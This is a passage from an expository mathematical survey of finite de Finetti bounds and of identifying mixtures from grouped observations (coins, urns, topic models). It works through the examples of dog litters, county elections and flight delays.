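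Some of the literature mixes the two norms. Gavalakis and colleagues define the distance with the factor of two but print the general bound as k(k − 1)/(2n). In that norm, two draws without replacement from n balls of different colours are at distance 2/n from two draws with replacement, which is twice the printed bound.

The second bound grows only in proportion to k, because drawing the same ball twice matters less when many balls share its colour. When half the balls are red, drawing without replacement makes the number of reds slightly less variable than the number of heads from a fair coin. For ten draws from 1,000 balls, the variance is 2.477 instead of 2.5. The general bound is 0.045, the two-colour bound is 0.02, and the actual distance is about 0.0025. For 100 draws, the general bound is 4.95, which is useless because no distance exceeds 1. The two-colour bound is 0.2, and the actual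 distance is about 0.025.

### Whether the bounds can be tighter

For the balanced urn of 1,000, no mixture is closer to the true distribution than the one that comes from putting the balls back. The probability of four, five or six reds in ten draws without replacement is 0.6587. A fair coin gives 0.6563 and any other coin gives less, so no mixture of coins can give more than 0.6563. Every mixture is therefore at least 0.0025 away from the true distribution, and the fair coin reaches this minimum. For balanced urns of two colours, the distance is roughly k/(4n) when k is a small part of n, so the bound has the right rate but is about eight times too large.

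For the general bound, the hardest case is an urn in which all the balls have different colours. Without replacement, no colour can come up twice. With replacement, repeats are the subject of the birthday problem. Freedman showed in 1977 that the total variation distance for this urn satisfies

$$1-e^{-k(k-1)/(2n)}\le\mathrm{TV}\le\frac{k(k-1)}{2n}.$$

For ten draws from 1,000 balls, the limits are 0.044 and 0.045. As Gavalakis and colleagues recount, Diaconis and Freedman also showed that no other mixture is closer to the draws from this urn than draws with replacement. So the general bound can't be improved by much if the number of possible values is unlimited.

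An algorithm that does well on independent data can fail badly on exchangeable data. In *Online Learning in the Random Order Model*, Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues (2025) construct an example in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses an action and then observes its loss. The algorithm keeps choosing the first action until one of its losses repeats, and only then starts to learn. If the losses are independent draws from a fixed list of T distinct values, a repeat comes after about 1.25√T rounds on average, or 40 rounds for T = 1,000. If the losses are the same list in shuffled order, none repeats, and the algorithm sticks with a bad action for all T rounds. Bernasconi and colleagues also show how to adapt algorithms designed for independent data to shuffled lists, by training them on samples drawn with replacement from the losses seen so far.

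Kerns and Székely object that the general bound is of little use even for moderate samples. A sequence with correlation −0.01 can't be much longer than 100, and with n = 100 the chance of a repeat in twelve draws is 0.50. The objection is weaker when the observations have few possible values. With two colours, the other bound gives 0.24 for the same draws, and the true distance is smaller than that.

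### Bounds on relative entropy

Total variation measures differences between probabilities, so it can be small even when the probabilities of rare sequences are off by a large factor. Someone who uses the mixture to compress data or compare hypotheses may care more about ratios. The relative entropy of P_k to M_k is the average of log(P_k/M_k) over sequences drawn from P_k. It also bounds total variation, which by Pinsker's inequality is at most the square root of half the relative entropy.

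Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Proof of a Finite de Finetti Theorem*, obtained the earliest of the bounds below, which applies to observations that take two values. They show that the first k members of the sequence share little information with each other once the number of ones in the whole sequence is fixed. Their aim was a new method of proof, and the bound is loose.

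Berta and colleagues removed the factor of log n and covered any discrete observations by using a different latent variable. They let an observer see some of the later draws and take the observer's forecast for a single draw as the component. The first k draws can share only a limited amount of information with all the later ones. Each later draw the observer sees can reveal further dependence only by using up part of that amount, so at some point little dependence remains among the first k draws. The bound is proportional to the entropy H of one draw, so it is small when the draws are nearly predictable.

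Johnson, Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis compared the urns again, using a bound that A. J. Stam had proved for draws with and without replacement. Their bound falls as (k/n)², which is the best possible rate when the number of values is fixed. Gavalakis and colleagues later extended a bound that Song, Attiah and Yu had proved for discrete values to observations of any kind. The extended bound doesn't depend on the number of values, and it is tight for an urn in which every ball has a different colour.

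The table applies these results to ten draws from the urn with 500 red and 500 blue balls. The actual relative entropy is about 0.00002.

| Source | Bound on relative entropy | Values covered | Result | Implied total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis | 5k² log n/(n − k) | two | 3.49 | no limit |
| Berta and colleagues | k(k − 1)H/(2(n − k + 1)) | any discrete | 0.031 | 0.125 |
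| Johnson, Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis | (c − 1)k(k − 1)/(2(n − 1)(n − k + 1)) | c values | 0.000045 | 0.0048 |
| Gavalakis and colleagues | −log(1 − k(k − 1)/(2n)) | any | 0.046 | 0.152 |

Johnson and colleagues' bound implies a total variation distance of at most 0.0048, which is about twice the actual distance and about a quarter of Diaconis and Freedman's bound of 0.02.

A stricter requirement is that no sequence at all should be much more likely under P_k than under M_k. The numbered balls give a bound of this kind directly. Draws with replacement avoid repeats with probability n!/((n − k)! nᵏ), so M_k is at least that number times P_k for every sequence. The error here grows as k²/n. Ye, Bergh and Datta (2026), in *Quantum de Finetti theorems for states and channels in any distance*, reduce it to k/n for a fixed number of values c, by proving that some mixture satisfies

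$$\left(1-\frac{ck}{n}\right)P_k\le M_k$$

for every sequence. With 30 draws from 1,000 balls of two colours, the older bound allows a sequence to be 1.55 times as likely in reality as under the mixture. The new one allows a factor of only 1.064.

### Some mixture, or only one

These theorems guarantee that some mixture predicts k observations well, but they don't exclude other mixtures that predict just as well. A small error is therefore not evidence that the data determine the mixing measure.

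The proofs, for example, give different mixing measures for the same urn. With 500 red and 500 blue balls, Diaconis and Freedman's measure puts all its weight on the bias 1/2. Ye and colleagues' formula gives a density proportional to p⁵⁰⁰(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, with standard deviation 0.016, which is the posterior from a uniform prior after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. The first measure describes a bag of identical coins, and the second describes a bag of coins with slightly different biases. For ten draws from the urn, their total variation errors are about 0.0025 and 0.005, both well within the guaranteed 0.02.

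Those two measures are at least close to each other, but in general they needn't be. If the truth is one of Newman's two bags, the other fits three tosses per coin exactly.

Increasing the sequence length n guarantees a better fit, because a longer sequence is closer to an infinite one. It doesn't make the mixing measure any more certain, since someone who sees only k observations per group still learns at most k moments. Increasing k rules out more mixing measures, but for a fixed n it also makes the guaranteed fit worse.

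The exact theorem about urns has the same limitation, because it guarantees uniqueness only when the law of all n draws is known. Suppose every urn holds two balls and someone draws only one from each, finding red half the time. Every urn may hold one red and one blue ball, or half the urns may hold two reds and the other half two blues. Drawing the second ball from each urn would show which is the case.

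Gavalakis and Kontoyiannis use the distribution of the fraction of ones among all n observations as their mixing measure, which is the same for every k. For an infinite sequence, this distribution converges as n grows, and the error for each fixed k goes to zero, so the limit represents every finite stretch of the sequence exactly. This proves the existence part of de Finetti's theorem, but proving uniqueness also requires k to grow.

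## Many coins tossed a few times each

Suppose someone draws many coins from a bag, tosses each three times, and finds that 0, 1, 2 and 3 heads each come up on a quarter of the coins. The first three moments of the mixing measure G are then 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4.

Both of Newman's bags fit these results exactly. One has biases spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the other has equal numbers of coins with biases 0.211 and 0.789. A third bag, in which two thirds of the coins are fair, a sixth always land heads and a sixth always land tails, also fits exactly.

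How much the ambiguity matters depends on the question. If a coin has just landed heads three times, its chance of heads on a fourth toss is m₄/m₃, which is 0.80 for the even spread, 0.78 for Newman's two kinds and 0.83 for the third bag. These forecasts are close, but the chance that the coin always lands heads is 2/3 if it came from the third bag and zero if it came from either of the others.

### A fourth toss

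The fourth moments of the three bags are 1/5, 7/36 and 5/24, so a fourth toss of each coin can tell them apart.

| Bag | 0 heads | 1 head | 2 heads | 3 heads | 4 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Biases 0.211 and 0.789 | 0.194 | 0.222 | 0.167 | 0.222 | 0.194 |
| Two thirds fair, the rest one-sided | 0.208 | 0.167 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.208 |

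The differences are small because the first three moments restrict the fourth to a narrow range. Any bag that fits the three-toss results has a fourth moment between 7/36 and 5/24. The best test between Newman's two bags compares how probable the observed counts are under each. With 500 coins, it is wrong about 12% of the time. Reducing that to 5% takes about 1,000 coins, or about 50 if each coin is tossed ten times.

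For the bag with two kinds of coin, the exact four-toss distribution rules out every other bag. The polynomial (p² − p + 1/6)² is zero at Newman's two biases and positive everywhere else. It has degree four, so the first four moments determine its average over the coins in a bag, which is zero for this bag. Any other bag with the same four moments must also have an average of zero, so it can only hold coins with those two biases, and the first moment then determines their shares. Newman calls such a mixing measure 4-rigid, and his general theorems cover many other kinds of observation.

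The even spread is never rigid, because however large N is, some bag with finitely many kinds of coin gives exactly the same probabilities for the results. With five tosses per coin, for example, a bag with biases of 0.113, 0.5 and 0.887 in the proportions 5 : 8 : 5 matches it.

### From counts to moments to a distribution

Tian and colleagues turn the results into an estimate of G in two steps. The first estimates the moments. If a coin shows X heads in N tosses, their estimate of the kth power of its bias is the fraction of all sets of k tosses in which every toss came up heads:

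$$\binom{X}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

For a coin with three heads in four tosses, three of the six pairs of tosses are both heads, so the estimate of p² is 1/2. Squaring the fraction of heads would give 9/16, but that method overestimates p² on average. For fair coins tossed four times, it averages 0.3125, while the pair estimate averages the correct value, 0.25. Averaging the corresponding estimates of p^k over all M coins estimates the kth moment of G, for every k up to N.

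The second step is to find a bag with those moments. Tian and colleagues lay a fine grid of possible biases between 0 and 1 and use a linear program to assign a share of the coins to each grid point. The shares cannot be negative and must add to 1. Within those limits, they are set to minimize the total gap between the bag's moments and the estimated ones. The program's size depends on the grid and on N, so more coins don't make it slower to solve.

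The program minimizes the gap because an exact match may not exist. Suppose 1,000 fair coins are tossed twice each, and 240 land heads twice, 240 land tails twice and 520 land once on each side. The estimated first and second moments are 0.5 and 0.24, but any bag with a mean of 0.5 has a second moment of at least 0.25.

A simpler method treats each coin's fraction of heads as its bias. If every coin is fair, the estimate from ten tosses each is off by a Wasserstein distance of 0.123, however many coins there are. With N tosses per coin, the error shrinks only as about 0.4/√N. The method does much better on some bags, such as the even spread, but someone who doesn't know G can't rely on that. The moment method works well for fair coins, because only a bag of fair coins has a first moment of 1/2 and a second moment of 1/4.

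### Why matching moments brings the bags close

Matching N moments doesn't determine G, as Newman's bags show, but Tian and colleagues prove that it keeps the Wasserstein distance between the estimate and G to at most π/N. Their proof uses the fact that this distance equals the largest difference between a function's average under one distribution and its average under the other, among functions whose slope is never steeper than 1.

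If two bags share their first N moments, every polynomial of degree N or less has the same average over both. Every function with such a limited slope is within π/(2N) of some polynomial of degree N or less, by a classical theorem of approximation theory that goes back to Dunham Jackson. Replacing the function by this polynomial changes each bag's average by at most π/(2N). The polynomial has the same average over both bags, so the function's averages differ by at most π/N.

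No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Suppose half the coins in one bag are fair, a quarter always land heads and a quarter always land tails. A second bag holds equal numbers of coins with biases 0.146 and 0.854. With three tosses per coin, both bags give 0, 1, 2 and 3 heads with probabilities 5/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 5/16. Yet the bags are 0.25 apart, about twice as far apart as Newman's. The distances from any estimated distribution to the two bags add up to at least 0.25, so the average error over the two bags is at least 0.125.

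Tian and colleagues use the same argument for every N. For each N, there are two distributions more than 1/(2N) apart that share their first N moments. If one of the two is chosen with equal probability to generate the data, every estimator has an expected error of at least half the distance between them. So every estimator has an expected error above 1/(4N) on some bag, and increasing M doesn't lower this bound. Guaranteeing an expected error of at most 0.01 for every bag therefore requires at least 25 tosses per coin.

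The same tools work for dice. In *Learning Arbitrary Statistical Mixtures of Discrete Distributions*, Li, Rabani and colleagues (2018) treat each document as a die rolled once per word. The sides are the words in the vocabulary, and the document's own mix of topics sets their probabilities. They estimate the distribution of these mixes across documents without restricting its form, and part of their method also combines a linear program with Jackson's theorem. They point out that higher accuracy requires longer documents, because some mixtures about ε apart cannot be told apart using documents with fewer than about 1/ε words.

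### How many coins are enough

With finitely many coins, the moments contain sampling errors. The proof then has to allow for the coefficients of the approximating polynomial, which multiply those errors and can be as large as 3^N. If G is the distribution of biases among the coins tossed and Ĝ is the estimate, Tian and colleagues' bound is

$$W(G,\hat G)\le\frac{\pi}{N}+3^N N\sqrt{\frac{3\ln(2N/\delta)}{M}}$$

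with probability at least 1 − δ.

The theorem gives a very weak practical guarantee. For ten tosses per coin, the first term is 0.31, and with δ = 0.05 the second falls below 0.1 only after about 600 trillion coins. Even the first term alone is smaller than the naive method's error on fair coins only when N is greater than 62. The theorem is valuable for its rate, 1/N instead of 1/√N. Experiments have to justify using the method on short groups.

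In simulations, Tian and colleagues tried the even spread, a bell-shaped distribution, and a bag of coins with biases of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. They used 10,000 and 100,000 coins, each tossed 2 to 14 times, and compared the recovered distributions with the naive ones. The naive estimate from ten tosses can only place coins at multiples of 1/10, but the linear program has no such restriction.

Some exponential growth in the number of coins needed is unavoidable. The first N moments confine the next one to an interval no longer than 1/4^N. So if two bags give the same probabilities for the results of N tosses per coin, they can differ by at most 1/2^N in total variation when each coin gets one more toss. For N = 10, that is less than 0.001, and we would need about a million coins, each tossed eleven times, for a gap of that size to reach two standard errors. The number of moments we can usefully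 estimate from M coins therefore grows only with the logarithm of M.

### Better use of the same tosses

Because of this limit, moment matching works poorly when N is well above log M. The estimates of the highest moments are then mostly noise, and matching them makes the answer worse. Vinayak and colleagues instead choose the distribution that makes the observed counts most probable. This maximum-likelihood estimate adapts to N and M without tuning. The table gives the rates at which the errors shrink, leaving out constants and assuming far more coins than tosses per coin.

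| Method | N up to about log M | N above about log M |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of heads for each coin | 1/√N | 1/√N |
| Moment matching | 1/N | fails |
| Maximum likelihood | 1/N | 1/√(N log M) |

Vinayak and colleagues prove the last rate for N up to about M^(2/9), and show that no method can achieve a better rate in that range. At this rate, adding coins reduces the error bound very little. Going from a thousand coins to a million doubles log M, so the bound falls by a factor of about 1.4.

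Maximum likelihood doesn't make G identifiable either. Vinayak and colleagues note that the best-fitting probabilities for the counts are unique, but many distributions of biases can produce them. If exactly a quarter of the coins show each possible number of heads in three tosses, from zero to three, all three bags at the start fit perfectly, and the algorithm will return whichever solution it reaches first. The error bound applies to every solution, which is possible because the solutions are fairly close to one another.

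Another refinement is to match different moments. Ordinary moments are hard to use because successive powers are so alike. For any bias p, p⁹ and p¹⁰ differ by less than 0.04, so the ninth and tenth moments are nearly equal for every bag, and noise easily hides the small differences that distinguish one bag from another. Chebyshev polynomials oscillate between −1 and 1, more often as their degree rises, so their averages overlap much less. Musco, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2024), in *Sharper Bounds for Chebyshev Moment Matching, with Applications*, explain that recovering a distribution to within about 1/N from N ordinary moments can require knowing those moments to within about 1/2^N. They prove that an error of about √k/N in the kth Chebyshev moment is tolerable, apart from logarithmic factors.

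That is a large improvement when the noise enters the Chebyshev moments directly, as when someone adds noise to protect people's privacy. Coin tosses benefit less, because converting counts of heads into a Chebyshev moment can multiply their errors by as much as 2^N. But a better bound on the coefficients of the approximating polynomials does carry over to coins, and Musco and colleagues use it to extend the range in which maximum likelihood has the best possible rate from about M^(2/9) tosses per coin to about M^(1/4). For a million coins, ignoring constants, that is an increase from 22 tosses to 32.

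They also explain why the range can't extend much beyond N = M. If each coin in the bag always lands heads or always lands tails, one toss reveals its bias completely. The only remaining error is in estimating the share of each kind. With M coins that error is about 1/√M, and tossing each coin more times can't reduce it.

### Filling the gap with assumptions

Getting a single answer from a few tosses per coin requires restricting which bags of coins to consider. Peng, Stijven and colleagues (2026) face this problem with HIV in *Estimating the Wasserstein barycenter of one-dimensional distributions under sparse sampling*. Each infected person carries a varied population of viruses, and some studies sequence fewer than ten per person. For any numerical feature of a virus and any threshold, each sequence falls either below or above the threshold. Each person is then a coin whose bias is the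 share of their viruses below the threshold.

One remedy from Peng and colleagues is to assume that the distribution of biases belongs to the beta family, which has two parameters. Two tosses per coin are then enough, because the first two moments determine both parameters. But the answer can then come from the assumption rather than the data. The even spread is the only beta distribution with first two moments of 1/2 and 1/3, so someone who tossed coins from Newman's other bag three times each would wrongly report an even spread, and the fit would look perfect.

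The alternative is to report limits, which Peng and colleagues mention but do not pursue. For example, 4p(1 − p) equals 1 for a fair coin and is never negative, so its average, 4(m₁ − m₂), is at least as large as the share of fair coins. In the opening example, this average is 2/3. The third bag has exactly that share of fair coins and Newman's two-kind bag has none, so the share is somewhere between zero and two thirds, and three tosses per coin can't narrow that range. Working from the lower moments is an old idea. *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) mentions interval estimates of this kind by Lord and Cressie in 1975 and by Sivaganesan and Berger in 1993.

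### Litters of puppies

Tian and colleagues used their method to ask whether all dog litters have the same chance of producing males, or whether the chance varies with the parents or the timing of mating. Each litter is a coin and each puppy is a toss. They estimated the first ten moments of the distribution of this chance across litters, using the litters with at least ten puppies in a Norwegian Kennel Club dataset of about 8,000 litters. The first two moments were about 0.497 and 0.249, and Tian and colleagues concluded that the distribution was indistinguishable from a single spike at 1/2.

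The first moment agrees with other data. *Relative Impact of Birth Weight and Early Growth on Neonatal Mortality* reports 4,235 males and 4,287 females among puppies born alive in French kennels. The fraction of males is also 0.497, well within sampling error of one half.

The second moment is weaker evidence than it looks. Tian and colleagues compare it with 0.25, the smallest possible value when the mean is exactly 1/2, but with a mean of 0.497 the minimum is 0.247. The reported figures imply a variance between litters of about 0.002, or a standard deviation of about 0.045, though because of rounding the standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.055. Whether this is more than noise depends on how many of the litters had ten or more puppies, which Tian and colleagues don't report. The standard error of the variance would be about 0.0004 with 8,000 litters of ten, but 0.0012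 with 1,000. So the data rule out large differences between litters, but perhaps not differences of a few percentage points.

The dataset is not large enough to reveal smaller differences. Tian and colleagues consider a case in which a tenth of litters have a chance of males below 0.45 or above 0.55, and say that detecting it would take a somewhat larger dataset. The variance in that case could be as small as 0.00025, which reaches two standard errors only with about 90,000 litters of ten.

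Differences between breeds would be even harder to find. *Distributions of Conception and Parturition in Dogs According to the Lunar Phase* reports 1.01 males per female in Golden Retrievers and 1.06 in Dobermanns, from only 78 litters across three breeds, and cites 1.09 for Labradors. Even if these ratios are right, the chance of a male ranges only from about 0.50 to 0.52.

The puppies in a litter can reasonably be treated as exchangeable, since the order in which someone lists them should not matter, but they may not be independent given a chance that their parents set. *Male fetuses negatively affect the vitality of the litter* finds that, in sheep, the survival rate of females was 9.6 percent lower in mostly male litters than in mostly female ones, while the survival rate of males was unaffected. If something similar happens in dogs before anyone counts the puppies, mostly male litters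 become more lopsided. The estimated variance would then rise even if all parents were equally likely to conceive sons. The puppies would still be exchangeable, but their latent variable would no longer be a property of the parents.

Human families are too small for this method to work well on each couple separately. *Signatures of sex ratio distortion in humans* instead analyzes the recorded sexes of 76,445 people in Utah family trees. Its program starts by giving each person a 1 in 100 chance of carrying a gene variant that skews the sex ratio of their children, then updates those chances using their relatives. Linking relatives substitutes for having larger families, but it requires assuming how the trait passes from parent to child.

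### Counties and flights

For American politics, Tian and colleagues treated 3,116 counties as coins and the eight presidential elections from 1976 to 2004 as tosses, with a Republican win as heads. Exchangeability is hard to believe here, because it requires a county to be as likely to vote Republican four times and then Democratic four times as to alternate between the parties. Counties change their allegiance over decades, and a landslide moves most of them in the same year. Landslides also mean that the counties aren't 3,116 independent draws.

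Ignoring the order of the elections can bias the estimated moments. Suppose every county had a 0.9 chance of voting Republican in four of the elections and a 0.1 chance in the other four. The average chance is 1/2, but the estimated second moment would be about 0.227, which is impossible for a bag of coins with that mean. The results within a county are negatively correlated, like draws from a small urn. In real data, this effect would hide some of the true variation between counties. Because the election dates are known, the assumption that order doesn't matter could be checked by comparing how often different orders occur, but the method uses only each county's total.

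Tian and colleagues checked the method on 25,156 flights from 2015, each defined by its airline and flight number. They measured how often each flight departed at least 15 minutes late. Every flight had at least 50 records, so the fractions of late departures in the full records gave a good approximation to the true distribution. Using only six or ten records per flight, the method recovered a distribution very close to this approximation, and repeated runs gave similar results.

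Delays on successive days are not exchangeable, because storms and holiday traffic affect several days in a row. But if the six records are a random sample from the whole year, they are exchangeable regardless of the weather. The algorithm then has to estimate the fraction of late departures among all of a flight's records for the year, of which there are at least 50, so the test is fair. Forecasting the next year's delays also requires assuming that a flight's tendency to be late persists, which a random sample from 2015 can't test.

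## Groups of observations from a few hidden types

Suppose every document in a large collection is about exactly one of K topics. A topic is a probability distribution over words, and each document consists of N words drawn independently from its topic. A reader sees only M bags of N words and has to work out the topics and how common each one is. In the terms used so far, each document is a group, its topic is the latent variable, and the mixing measure G gives each topic its share of the documents.

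One word per document is not enough, because a single broad topic could have produced the same word frequencies. Longer documents help, but if the distribution G over topics can be anything, an error of order 1/N remains for documents of N words, however many documents there are. If G is limited to K topics and the documents are long enough, the error shrinks toward zero as the number of documents grows.

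In *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, Vandermeulen and Scott (2015) prove that if each document has 2K − 1 words, the exact distribution of documents fits only one mixture of K or fewer topics. The topics must differ from each other but may overlap heavily, and the result holds for any kind of observation, not just words. Vandermeulen and Scott also prove that, for any K of at least two, 2K − 2 words are not always enough. So three topics may require five words per document, and fifty may require 99.

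W. R. Blischke had already proved this result for coins in 1964, and Rabani, Schulman and Swamy had proved it for finite vocabularies in *Learning Mixtures of Arbitrary Distributions over Large Discrete Domains* (2012).

### Two kinds of coin

If we record only whether each word is on some list, such as a list of sporting terms, a topic acts like a biased coin. With two kinds of coin, the theorem requires three tosses per group.

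In one bag, half the coins have bias 0.3 and half have bias 0.7. In another, a fifth have bias 0.1 and four fifths have bias 0.6. The biases in both bags have first moment 0.5 and second moment 0.29, so two tosses per coin cannot distinguish the bags, but three can.

| Bag | 0 heads | 1 head | 2 heads | 3 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half at 0.3, half at 0.7 | 0.185 | 0.315 | 0.315 | 0.185 |
| A fifth at 0.1, four fifths at 0.6 | 0.197 | 0.279 | 0.351 | 0.173 |

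The total variation distance between the rows is 0.048, which reaches two standard errors after about 430 coins.

Any four biases give a pair of bags like this. Alternate biases in sorted order go in the same bag, so 0.1 and 0.6 go in one and 0.3 and 0.7 in the other. Each bias has a share of its bag proportional to one over the product of its distances from the other three biases. That product is 0.024 for both 0.3 and 0.7, so their shares are equal. It is 0.06 for 0.1 and 0.015 for 0.6, so their shares are in the ratio one to four.

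The same recipe with 2K biases gives two bags of K types each that give the same distribution of results over 2K − 2 tosses. Vandermeulen and Scott prove that such bags exist by noting that the number of heads in 2K − 2 tosses can take only 2K − 1 values, so the distributions for 2K different coins can't be linearly independent. The same problem can arise with topics if every topic is a blend of the same two word distributions in different proportions. The proportions then act as biases, however large the vocabulary is.

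### Why 2K − 1 observations are enough

The theorem follows from the lemma that the (n − 1)th tensor powers of n distinct distributions are linearly independent. The Nth tensor power of a distribution is the joint distribution of N independent draws from it. Distributions are linearly independent if a weighted sum of them, with negative weights allowed, equals zero everywhere only when every weight is zero.

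To prove the lemma, pick a target topic T and any other topic S. Since they differ, some set A of words has probability a under T and a different probability b under S. Give a word the score

$$f=\frac{\mathbf 1_A-b}{a-b},$$

where the indicator is 1 for words in A and 0 for the rest. The average score is 1 for words drawn from T and 0 for words drawn from S.

Each of the n − 1 topics other than T has its own score. We apply each score to a different one of n − 1 words and multiply the results. The words are independent given the topic, so the average of the product is the product of the averages. This is 1 for a document about T. For a document about any other topic it is 0, because one of the factors averages 0. Under a weighted sum of the tensor powers, the average product is therefore the weight on T. If the sum is zero everywhere, the weight on T must be zero. T could have been any topic,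 so all the weights must be zero.

Suppose two mixtures, each with at most K topics, give the same distribution of 2K − 1 words. Together they contain at most 2K different topics. The difference between the two distributions is zero, and it is also a weighted sum of the topics' tensor powers, where each topic's weight is its share in one mixture minus its share in the other. By the lemma, all these weights are zero, so every topic has the same share in both mixtures and the mixtures are identical.

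If the target in the example with two bags of coins is a bias of 0.3, the score against 0.7 is −0.75 for heads and 1.75 for tails. The score against 0.1 is 4.5 for heads and −0.5 for tails, and the score against 0.6 is −4/3 for heads and 2 for tails. The product of the three scores, each from a different toss, averages 1/2 for the bag that contains coins of bias 0.3 and 0 for the other bag.

Vandermeulen and Scott prove the lemma by induction, treating the distributions as vectors in a Hilbert space. The shorter argument with products simplifies one that Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher (2022) use for a more general result in *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples*.

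### Rivals with more types

The theorem compares a K-type mixture only with mixtures of K types or fewer. In a third bag, an eighth of the coins have bias 0.1, three quarters are fair and an eighth have bias 0.9. On three tosses, this bag gives exactly the same probabilities as the bag with biases 0.3 and 0.7. On four tosses they differ slightly, and the probability of four heads is 0.129 for the bag with three kinds of coin and 0.124 for the bag with two.

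In *An Operator Theoretic Approach to Nonparametric Mixture Models*, Vandermeulen and Scott (2016) call a mixture determined if no other mixture, with any finite number of types, gives the same distribution of the observations. They prove that 2K observations always determine a mixture of K types, but 2K − 1 do not always.

The extra observation makes it possible to use a square. Suppose a rival mixture includes a topic R that is not one of the true K topics. Multiplying K scores, one against each true topic, gives a product score on K words that averages 1 for R and 0 for every true topic. This score can be applied to the first K words of a document and to the last K words, and the two results multiplied. For any topic, the average of the result is a square, so it can't be negative. The overall average is 0 under the true mixture, but at least R's share under the rival, since no other topic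 can cancel R's contribution. The two mixtures therefore give different distributions of 2K words. A rival that gives the same distribution as the true mixture can use only the true topics, and the lemma then fixes their shares.

For coins, the squared score is a polynomial of degree 2K in the bias, like the one that ruled out every alternative to Newman's bag. It also rules out bags with a continuous distribution of biases.

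### Topics that are not blends of one another

If all K topics are linearly independent, three words per document are enough to identify the mixture, rather than 2K − 1, and four determine it. Three coins are never linearly independent, because every bias is a weighted sum of any two others, but topics over a vocabulary of thousands of words have much more room to differ. This matters for short texts such as tweets, which would be useless for finding more than a handful of topics if 2K − 1 words were always required.

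Many sets of K topic vectors can produce the same table of how often each pair of words occurs together, because a matrix can be written as a sum of simple products in many ways. The third word adds more tables that the same topics must produce. Documents whose third word is "goal" are about the same topics but in different proportions, so they have a different pair table. Every other third word gives a similar table, and only one set of topics can produce all of them.

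Elizabeth Allman, Catherine Matias and John Rhodes proved this in 2009 using a theorem Joseph Kruskal published in 1977. Kruskal's theorem concerns a three-way table that is a sum of r terms, each a product of three vectors. The terms' first vectors form one list, their second vectors another, and their third vectors a third. The Kruskal rank of a list is the largest k for which every k of its vectors are linearly independent. If the Kruskal ranks of the three lists add up to at least 2r + 2, the table can't be written as any other sum of r or fewer such terms. With three words per document and K linearly independent topics, r and all three ranks equal K, so the condition holds whenever K is at least two.

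Another squaring argument shows that four words are enough to rule out larger rivals. When the topics are independent, each has a score that averages 1 for that topic and 0 for all the others. Any topic R in a matching rival must be a weighted sum of the true topics, with weights c₁ to c_K, since otherwise a squared score on two words would reveal a difference. If we score one word for topic i and another for a different topic j, the product averages 0 for every true topic and c_i c_j for R. With two more words scored the same way, the product of all four scores averages (c_i c_j)² for R, which must be zero for the rival to match. So R can have only one nonzero weight, which makes it one of the true topics.

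If the weights can't be negative, then neither can c_i c_j, so the squaring is unnecessary and two words are enough. The weights can't be negative if the topics are jointly irreducible, which means that any weighted sum of them that is a probability distribution has no negative weights. This holds, for example, if each topic has an anchor word that no other topic uses, as "offside" might be for football. Vandermeulen and Scott note that it can also hold without anchor words.

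Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher fill in the cases between coins and fully independent topics. If every k of the K topics are linearly independent, N words identify the mixture whenever

$$N\ge\frac{2K-1}{k-1}.$$

The proof splits each document into three blocks and treats each block as one observation. A block of n words raises the Kruskal rank from k to n(k − 1) + 1, up to a maximum of K. When no block reaches that maximum, the three ranks add up to N(k − 1) + 3, and requiring this sum to be at least 2K + 2 gives the formula. Any two different topics are linearly independent, so k is at least 2, and setting k = 2 gives the original 2K − 1.

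| Topics | Words to identify | Words to determine | For ten topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| All different | 2K − 1 | 2K | 19 and 20 |
| Every k independent | (2K − 1)/(k − 1), rounded up | an even number, at least 1 + (2K − 2)/(k − 1) | 4 and 4 if k = 7 |
| All independent | 3 | 4 | 3 and 4 |
| Jointly irreducible | 2 | 2 | 2 and 2 |

None of the bounds for identifying a mixture can be lowered without further assumptions. When every k topics are independent, there is a small gap between the bound that Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher prove sufficient for determining a mixture and the one they prove necessary.

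Simplifying the vocabulary can increase the number of words needed per document, and the formula gives that number. Frequencies of word combinations are hard to estimate when there are thousands of words, so an analyst might sort the words into clusters and record only each word's cluster. If the topics are otherwise unrelated, using d clusters makes every d topics linearly independent. For fifty topics, three words per document are still enough with 34 clusters, but twelve clusters require nine words and two clusters require 99.

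Ritchie, Vandermeulen and Scott (2020), in *Consistent Estimation of Identifiable Nonparametric Mixture Models from Grouped Observations*, think that groups of fewer than 2K − 1 observations are probably enough in practice, and they concentrate on pairs. They apply their method to tweets and to radiation detectors. Two detectors side by side can record two particles from the same unknown source, but recording three at once may be very rare. Their estimates converge to the true components if the mixture is identifiable, K is known and the components have square-integrable densities.

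Some methods for topic models break long documents into groups of two or three words, which can also waste data. These small groups are enough to identify the topics if the topics are linearly independent. But if ten topics are all mixtures of the same two distributions, documents of 19 words identify them, while triples cut from those documents may not.

### How many documents it takes

Even when a mixture is identifiable, the number of documents needed to recover it can be enormous.

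For example, 2K biases can be spaced evenly from 0 to 1 and assigned alternately to two bags, with the shares from the recipe above. The Wasserstein distance between the bags is 1/(2K − 1), but 2K − 2 tosses of a coin have the same distribution of results whichever bag it comes from. With n = 2K − 1 tosses, the total variation distance between the two distributions of results is n!/nⁿ. The last column of the table gives the number of coins at which this distance reaches two standard errors.

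| Types K | Tosses per coin | Distance between the bags | Distance between the results | Coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.333 | 0.22 | 20 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.200 | 0.038 | 680 |
| 5 | 9 | 0.111 | 0.00094 | 1.1 million |
| 10 | 19 | 0.053 | 0.00000006 | 260 trillion |

So ten types are in principle identifiable from 19 tosses of each coin, but telling these two bags apart that way would take more coins than anyone could toss.

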